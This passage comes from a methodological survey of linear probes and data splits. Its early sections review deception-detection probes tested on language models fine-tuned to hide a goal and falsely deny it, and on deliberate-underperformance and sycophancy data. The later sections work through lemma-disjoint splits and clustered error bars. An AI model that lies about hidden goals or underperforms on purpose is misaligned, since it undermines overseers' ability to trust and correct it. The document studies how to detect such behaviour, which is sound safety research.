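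All the earlier probes in the table confuse truth with compliance. Language models usually follow instructions and usually tell the truth, so the two go together unless a researcher deliberately separates them. Von Klinski and colleagues separated them by adding questions to their new probe's training data where the instructions require a false answer. This trained the probe to avoid the mistakes that the likelihood and compliance tests measure. Its score of 0.976 with the same character instructions is more impressive than its results on those tests, because the characters were not in its training data.

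A probe can pass all three tests and still fail elsewhere. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three but scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't found all the confounding properties.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a lie. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) labelled some texts honest even though they contain false or deceptive statements, and tested two existing deception probes on them. The texts included sarcasm, games that ask for wrong answers only, characters such as a medieval peasant, and requests to recite or translate a deceptive line. The probes often flagged these texts, and Gupta and colleagues take this as a sign that the probes respond to surface cues and framing.

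Von Klinski and colleagues' test labels a medieval physician's false claim as a lie, while Gupta and colleagues' test labels a medieval peasant's false claim as honest, so no probe can do well on both. A probe trained on role-play scenarios ranked fairly well in von Klinski and colleagues' study but raised false alarms in Gupta and colleagues' study. Both results would be explained if the probe responds to false statements whatever their purpose. Better splits between training and test data can't resolve this conflict, because researchers first have to decide whether the probe should detect falsehood, contradiction of the model's default answers, or an attempt to mislead.

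### The same words, true from one model and false from another

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) chose to detect statements that a model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to mislead anyone. They built a training set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of sources, with equal numbers of true and false cases. They controlled for transcript length and number of messages, and limited each family to 8,000 transcripts.

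About three quarters of the transcripts end with an added question, such as whether the assistant answered accurately, and the assistant replies "yes" or "no". A "yes" is honest if the first answer was true and a lie if it was false, and the reverse holds for "no". A probe that adds separate scores for the first answer and the reply can't separate the honest cases from the lies, for the same reason that linear classifiers accepted "banana is an animal". A linear probe can succeed on all four cases only if the model's vector already combines the reply with the truth of the first answer.

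Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested their probes on eight versions of Qwen3.6 27B, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. The same denial is a lie from a version that has the goal but honest from one that doesn't, so a classifier given only the denial can't distinguish the two cases. In one such comparison, the probe's AUROC was 0.995.

They also tested whether the probes could distinguish a version's false denials of its own goal from its honest denials of other goals. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight versions, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last. The researchers had trained the probes only on other kinds of falsehood, so the probes couldn't have memorised which goal belonged to which version. The scores may be somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only lies that a separate check of the model's written reasoning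 had flagged, and honest denials that it hadn't flagged.

A simpler measure did about as well as a trained probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The median AUROC over the eight versions was 0.913 for this measure and 0.908 for their most flexible probe. The results are therefore strong evidence that the model's internal state distinguishes the two kinds of denial, but weaker evidence that detecting the difference requires a trained probe.

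### Restricting the probe to directions that transfer

A large and varied training set is expensive, so other researchers have tried to remove data set cues by limiting the probe's input. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained deception probes for Llama 3.1 8B on role-play scenarios and tested them on three other data sets. They represented each vector by its coordinates along the top 100 principal components, the directions along which the training vectors vary most.

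These components contain enough information, since probes trained on the test data sets themselves reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.95. But it is hard to choose the right components without labels from the new data. Yoo and Skapars first used those labels to choose, adding whichever component most improved the result. With only 8 to 15 components on average, probes whose weights came entirely from the role-play data did nearly as well as probes trained on the new data. This result is an upper limit, because a real user wouldn't have the labels.

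They then showed a language model the training examples at each component's two extremes, and had it describe the contrast and rate how well it was likely to carry over to other situations. The 19 highest-rated components gave the following AUROC scores.

| Test data | All information | 19 selected components | Components chosen with test labels | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading reports | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 78% |
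| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 25% |

On the remaining data set, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, which left little room for improvement. The method worked well on one of the two difficult data sets and helped only slightly on the other. Yoo and Skapars tested it on one model with one source of training data.

Probes restricted to the components with the largest weights in the ordinary probe transferred no better than the ordinary probe itself. A large weight shows that a component separates the training examples, but the component may do so by tracking a cue specific to the role-play data rather than deception.

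In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) obtained their directions from characters instead of a labelled data set. They had Llama 3.2 3B answer the same ten questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as an archivist. They averaged the vectors for each character and found the directions along which these averages differed most. Because every character answered the same questions, topic should contribute little to those directions. They built similar directions for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

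They then trained probes on only three numbers per text, its positions along the three leading directions. Across five deception and five sycophancy data sets, these probes transferred better than ordinary ones for most pairs of different training and test sets. The gains were largest where ordinary probes had done worst. The sycophancy data fell into two clusters, and ordinary probes had transferred poorly between them.

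Accuracy sometimes fell when the training and test data came from the same data set. Some of this loss may be a correction to an inflated score, because a probe that relied on cues specific to that data set would be less accurate without them.

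## Designing a split: a worked example and its costs

A tense task is convenient for showing how to plan a split because each example has a single target word. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an encoder's sentence vectors carry the tense of the main verb. She chooses 200 English verbs and takes one past and one present form of each, such as "walked" and "walks". For each of these 400 forms, she collects from novels 100 sentences in which it is the main verb, giving her 40,000 sentences, half of them in the past tense.

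She keeps only sentences with third-person singular subjects, because "walks" requires one while "walked" can take any subject. If she accepted every sentence, "I" and "they" would be subjects only in the past-tense sentences, and a probe could use them to detect the tense without using the verb.

### Choosing the unit to hold out

She then has to decide which examples are too similar to be on opposite sides of the split.

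| Unit | Examples that stay together | What can still occur on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Form | All sentences with "walked" | Other forms, such as "walks" |
| Lemma | All sentences with any form of "walk" | Endings such as "-ed", and similar verbs such as "stroll" |
| Subword | All verbs that share a token | Similar verbs |
| Template | All sentences built on one pattern | The verbs themselves |

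The 2018 suite held out forms, but doing that here would cause a problem because each verb has one past and one present form, so a label recalled from one is always wrong for the other. If 60% of the forms are in training, about 60% of the test forms have their verb's other form in training. A probe that only recalled labels by lemma would get all of those wrong and guess on the rest, so it would score 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 20%. A real probe wouldn't be this extreme, but unless lemmas are held out, any tendency to recall verbs would lower its score and make the vectors seem to encode less about tense than they do.

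Lemmas shared between training and test data raise a probe's score when all forms of a word have the same label. He et al. trained probes to predict which broad dictionary category a token belongs to. Their main split for this analysis treats "dog", "Dog" and "dog" preceded by a space as separate items, so one can appear in the training data and another in the test data. They therefore repeated the analysis with all variants of each lemma on the same side of the split.

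The lemma isn't always the right unit, though. Houghton and colleagues compared noun and verb uses of the same word, and they treated "walk" and "walking" as separate items. Pooling them would have meant comparing different tokens, which a model can tell apart without using context.

How much subwords matter depends on the words and the model. Acs and colleagues report that their target words break into an average of 3.1 pieces in multilingual BERT and 2.6 in XLM-RoBERTa, a similar model, so different words may often share a piece. But Houghton and colleagues studied common English words, which were all single tokens in the Pythia models.

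Shared endings are harder to handle. If a model splits off "ed" as a token, grouping verbs by shared tokens would put every verb with that token in one group, leaving little to split. It is more practical to hold out lemmas and report results for irregular verbs such as "went" separately.

Some tasks require keeping two kinds of unit separate between the training and test sets. *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* (2023) tested whether a probe can recognise idiomatic uses of 28 phrases, each made of a verb and a noun. The training set contained phrases whose verbs also occur in other phrases, and the test set contained phrases whose verbs occur in no other phrase, so the probe couldn't recall either the phrase or its verb from training.

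### The grouping algorithm

Once she has chosen the lemma, the researcher can build the split in six steps:

1. Record the unit of every example, here the lemma of its main verb.
2. Link any two examples that share a unit, and put all examples connected by a chain of links into one group.
3. Sort the groups by how common their verbs are, and cut the list into bands of 20.
4. Shuffle each band, then assign 12 of its groups to training, 3 to tuning and 5 to the test.
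5. Within each part, remove sentences until both labels are equally common and their verbs are about equally frequent.
6. List the units in each part and check that no unit is on two lists.

This gives 120 verbs (24,000 sentences) for training, 30 verbs (6,000 sentences) for tuning and 50 verbs (10,000 sentences) for the test. The labels are balanced because every verb has 100 sentences in each tense. The bands give each part a similar mix of common and rare verbs. She still has to compare the frequencies of the past and present forms, because "said" is much more common in novels than "says", and a probe might use a trace of word frequency as a cue.

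The chains in step 2 matter when there is more than one unit. Suppose she had written ten templates and used every verb in each of them. Sentences with the same verb or the same template would be linked, so all the sentences would end up in one group. She would have to split the verbs and templates separately and discard the mixed sentences, as with word pairs. With a quarter of the verbs and a quarter of the templates in the test, only one sentence in sixteen would have both a new verb and a new template.

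*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) uses a lemma split of this kind for word pairs. If "body" and "leg" form a training pair, no test pair contains "body", "bodies", "leg" or "legs". The study divides the lemmas into parts before assigning the pairs, so the separation also holds under cross-validation, in which each part of the data is used once as the test set.

Balancing the labels does not replace grouping. Li and Subramani split 54,816 examples at random while keeping the proportion of each inflection the same in every part. The 11,720 word forms had almost five examples each on average, so many test forms must also have occurred in training. They relied on a control task instead, and the inflection probes had a selectivity of about 0.4 to 0.6. This selectivity makes memorising a less likely explanation, but a split by lemma would have tested directly whether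 the probes work on new words.

### Why the tuning set needs its own verbs

The researcher uses the tuning set to choose settings such as the size of the probe. Shwartz and colleagues noticed that when the tuning set shares words with the training set, it favours settings that help the probe memorise.

Suppose that a large probe scores 97% on new sentences with training verbs and 80% on new verbs, while a small one scores 94% and 85%. If her tuning set contained training verbs, she would choose the large probe and score 80% on the test. She would choose the small probe and score 85% if the tuning set contained new verbs instead. The 80% would be an accurate score for the large probe, but it would lead her to underestimate how much a probe can extract from the vectors.

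The tuning verbs must also be absent from the test. Otherwise she would choose settings that happen to suit some of the test verbs, and the final score would be slightly too high.

### What overlapping lemmas did to inflection scores

Research on morphological inflection shows how much the choice of unit for splitting the data can affect a result. In this task, a network receives a lemma and a set of grammatical features, such as "walk" and "past tense", and has to produce the form "walked". Splitting the data raises the same problem here as it does for a probe. A random split can put one form of a word in training and another in the test, which makes the test easier. A network trained on the German plural "Männer" ("men") only has to add an "n" to get the dative plural "Männern", whereas from "Mann" alone it would have to guess how the plural is formed.

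*Lemmas Matter, But Not Like That* (Payne and Kodner, 2025) re-examined a 2022 result in which accuracy fell by an average of 30 points when the training and test data shared no lemmas. The 2022 comparison had changed the training data as well as the test data, and the new training sets had nearly as many items as the old ones but about 29% fewer lemmas.

Payne and Kodner used a single training set and a test set in which half of the items had lemmas from the training set and half had new ones. Averaged over 36 languages and three networks, accuracy was 92.2% on known lemmas and 80.9% on new ones, a drop of 11 points. The drop ranged from 8 points for one network to 17 for another.

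They say that the missing lemmas inflated the earlier result, but they estimate the effect at only about 2.5 points. Differences in the languages and networks probably explain more of the gap. Half the languages in the 2022 study had no more than 141 training lemmas, while the median in the new study was 1,015. Accuracy on new lemmas falls steeply when a network has few lemmas to learn from.

Kodner, Payne and colleagues (2023), in *Morphological Inflection*, found that new combinations of grammatical features lowered accuracy by almost 50 points, while new lemmas lowered it by less than 2. Kodner, Khalifa and Payne (2023), in *Exploring Linguistic Probes for Morphological Generalization*, then tested three networks on English, Spanish and Swahili verbs. The table gives the networks' accuracy in per cent.

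| Network | Lemma and features seen | New lemma | New features | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHR-TRM (transformer) | 94.4 | 82.7 | 52.9 | 36.5 |
| CLUZH (transducer) | 93.9 | 95.4 | 47.1 | 48.9 |
| ENC-DEC (recurrent) | 93.8 | 86.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

The three networks score almost the same when the lemma and the features both appeared in training. They are up to 13 points apart on new lemmas and 50 points apart on new features. Some of the items with new features are unfair, because a network trained without any English past tenses can't predict that they usually end in "-ed". But a researcher who held out only lemmas would have missed the largest difference between these networks.

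The tense researcher can borrow the design with one training set and two test sets. She sets aside 20 of the 100 sentences for each training form, which gives her 4,800 test sentences with familiar verbs and leaves 19,200 for training. She can then compare the same probe's results on familiar and new verbs. Her comparison includes common verbs, unlike the seen/unseen comparison in *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing*.

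### Checks to run before trusting the score

She also trains three simpler classifiers on the same sentences. One is a lookup table of verb forms. Another counts the words in the sentence after she deletes the main verb. The third is the same probe on an untrained encoder.

Finally, she makes sure that 1,500 of the 10,000 test sentences with new verbs are conflicting, such as "She says that he left when it rained". Conflicting sentences are rare, so she has to look for them. The accuracies below, in per cent, are invented.

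| Classifier | Familiar verbs | New verbs | New verbs, conflicting sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Word counts without the main verb | 74 | 73 | 21 |
| Probe on the untrained encoder | 93 | 66 | 38 |
| Probe on the trained encoder | 96 | 85 | 64 |

The lookup table's score falls from 100% to 50%, as it should. If it had scored clearly above 50% on new verbs, some test forms would also have been in the training set, and she would have had to fix the split before looking at any other result.

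The word-count classifier scores 73% on new verbs without access to the main verb, so the other words in the sentence reveal much of the answer. This makes 73% a better baseline than 50%. The classifier's score of 21% on conflicting sentences shows that these other words are mostly verbs whose tense usually matches the main verb's.

The untrained encoder does almost as well as the trained one on familiar verbs but loses 27 points on new ones, because its probe had mostly memorised verbs. With only a random split, the researcher would have seen scores of about 93% and 96% and might have concluded that training the encoder made little difference.

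The trained encoder's probe loses 11 points on new verbs but still scores 12 points higher than the word counts. Its 64% on conflicting sentences is above chance, so it must get some information from the main verb. But this is far below its overall score of 85%, which suggests that it also relies on the other verbs. She can reasonably conclude that the tense of the main verb is partly readable for verbs the probe has never seen. She shouldn't report the 85% without the other two columns.

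### The number of independent test items

With 10,000 test sentences, 85% looks like a very precise figure. For independent items, the standard error of an accuracy p is

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

which gives 0.36 points for n = 10,000. But the sentences aren't independent, because 100 of them share each verb form. If the probe is either right about all the sentences with "muttered" or wrong about all of them, they provide only one piece of evidence. With 100 independent forms instead of 10,000 sentences, the standard error is 3.6 points, ten times as large.

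Most cases lie between these extremes. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard formula from survey research called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here m is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between the results of two items from the same group. Dividing the number of sentences by the design effect gives the effective number of independent items. For 100 forms with 100 sentences each, the results are:

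| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective number of items | Standard error at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.36 points |
| 0.1 | 10.9 | 917 | 1.2 points |
| 0.3 | 30.7 | 326 | 2.0 points |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 3.6 points |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the standard error more than three times as large, and correlations in other kinds of test can be larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports standard errors for language models on question-answering tests whose questions come in groups. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 by the formula above. On MGSM, which has the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, the correlation is about 0.3.

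Miller's clustered standard error estimates the effect of the correlation from the results, so the researcher doesn't have to guess the correlation. It does this by adding up how often items in the same group are right or wrong together. Since she held out whole lemmas, she should use the 50 lemmas as her groups. If the probe got either all 200 sentences right or all 200 wrong for each lemma, the standard error would be 5.0 points.

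Fifty is also about the smallest number of groups for which the method is reliable. *GYROval* cites it as a common minimum and warns that with only 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate has a rate of 8 to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) is more sceptical of such standard errors for small tests, even when they account for groups. It suggests a Bayesian model instead, in which the groups' accuracies vary around a common average.

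Adding more sentences per verb would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.3, doubling the number to 200 per verb raises the effective number of items from 326 to 329, while reducing it to 10 still leaves 270. If she can collect 10,000 test sentences, 1,000 verb forms with 10 sentences each would give an effective number of 2,703 and a standard error of 0.7 points. She could also use cross-validation so that each of her 200 verbs is in the test set once, although the results from different rounds aren't fully independent because their training sets overlap.

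With the 50 lemmas as groups, the probe's 12-point lead over the word-count classifier has a standard error of up to 8.1 points if she treats the two scores as unrelated. Miller recommends first calculating the difference between the classifiers on each item, which gives a more precise comparison. If they tend to make errors on the same verbs, with a correlation of 0.5, the upper figure falls to about 5.8 points.

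### What a disjoint split can miss

A disjoint split can also make a vector look less informative than it is, partly because held-out words tend to be rare. Kodner, Payne and colleagues tried filling their training sets in proportion to word frequency, which resembles how people encounter words but leaves rarer ones for the test. The frequency bands in the worked example avoid this problem, but they keep some of the most common verbs out of training.

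The probe may also have seen too few different verbs to learn the rule. Payne and Kodner found that accuracy on new lemmas rises with the number of lemmas in training. The tense researcher can check this by training on 30, 60 and 120 verbs. If accuracy on new verbs is still rising at 120, her 85% underestimates the accuracy a probe could reach with more training verbs.

A more basic limit is that an encoder may represent the same property differently for each word. A probe trained on other verbs would then miss information that is present in the vector. Houghton and colleagues measured the part of a vector that is specific to one word in one class, which they call the interaction, and their results suggest how large this problem could be. For nouns and verbs, the interaction accounted for 10 to 25% of the variation among averaged vectors at the last layer, while what all nouns or all verbs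 share accounted for 5 to 10%. For subjects and objects, the two shares were about equal.

They also tested whether the interaction carries usable information. They removed the direction that separates the two classes across all words, then trained a separate probe for each word, for instance to distinguish "walk" as a noun from "walk" as a verb. In the largest model of each of the two families they studied, these probes were 90% and 94% accurate at telling nouns from verbs, and 80% and 84% accurate at telling subjects from objects. With shuffled labels, accuracy was about 50%.

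This is good evidence that removing one shared direction leaves a lot of class information behind, but some of that information may not be specific to one word. Some groups of words may share a further direction that a disjoint split would reveal. The probes might also have used information from neighbouring words. Houghton and colleagues found that the preceding context predicts only 8 to 21% of the interaction at the last layer, but they checked this on averaged vectors. The probes used the vectors of individual tokens, which contain more context.

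The researcher studying tense could run a similar test on verbs such as "put" and "cut", whose past and present forms can look the same. She would train one probe on some of the sentences with "put" and another only on sentences with other verbs, then test both on the remaining "put" sentences. If the first scored 90% and the second 70%, the vectors would contain information about the tense of "put" that doesn't transfer from other verbs. For a fair comparison, she should train both probes on the same number of sentences and check how well the neighbouring words alone predict the tense.

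### Several biased splits instead of one random split

The score from a single split depends partly on how the verbs happen to be divided. Kodner, Payne and colleagues repeated each split five times with different random choices. The gap between the best and worst score averaged about 4 points for ordinary random splits and 12 to 13 points for splits in which about half of the test items had new features. *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* also reports results for many random choices of 7 test phrases alongside its fixed split. The researcher studying tense should repeat her split several times and report the range of scores.

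Repeating a random split doesn't show how a probe would do on different kinds of text. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues, 2020) argues that random splits make results look too good. It recommends testing on several new samples or, if none can be collected, on several deliberately biased splits.

Søgaard and colleagues tested this on seven language tasks, including word content and word swap from the 2018 suite, with BERT as the encoder. In one biased split, every test sentence was longer than every training sentence. In another, the test set was a cluster of similar sentences, far from the training data. They took the new samples from Project Gutenberg, an online library, and prepared them in the same way as the original data. The table gives the share of a random baseline's errors that the probe avoided.

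| Test data | Word content | Word swap |
|---|---|---|
| Original split | 0.520 | 0.800 |
| Random split | 0.527 | 0.808 |
| Sentences with the rarest words | 0.339 | 0.731 |
| Longest sentences | 0.232 | 0.695 |
| Cluster of similar sentences | 0.250 | 0.706 |
| New books | 0.279 | 0.450 |

On word swap, where chance is 50%, these figures correspond to an accuracy of about 90% with the random split and 73% on the new books. The biased splits gave about 85%, which is closer to the result on new books but still too high. On word content, the two most biased splits gave slightly lower scores than the new books. Across all seven tasks, the average squared difference from the result on new data was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for the length split and 0.011 for the cluster split.

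Biased splits are therefore better guides on average, but they don't give a reliable lower limit. The new books may also differ more from the original ones than Søgaard and colleagues intended, since Project Gutenberg contains mostly older works. A lower score isn't necessarily more accurate, either. For a probe, a biased split is useful mainly because the researcher knows what she changed.

A disjoint target split is a biased split, and she can combine it with others. While keeping the training and test verbs separate, she could train on short sentences and test on long ones, train on some authors and test on others, or train on regular verbs and test on irregular ones. If accuracy stayed near 85% on long sentences and new authors but fell to 60% on irregular verbs, the probe would probably be relying on the ending "-ed".
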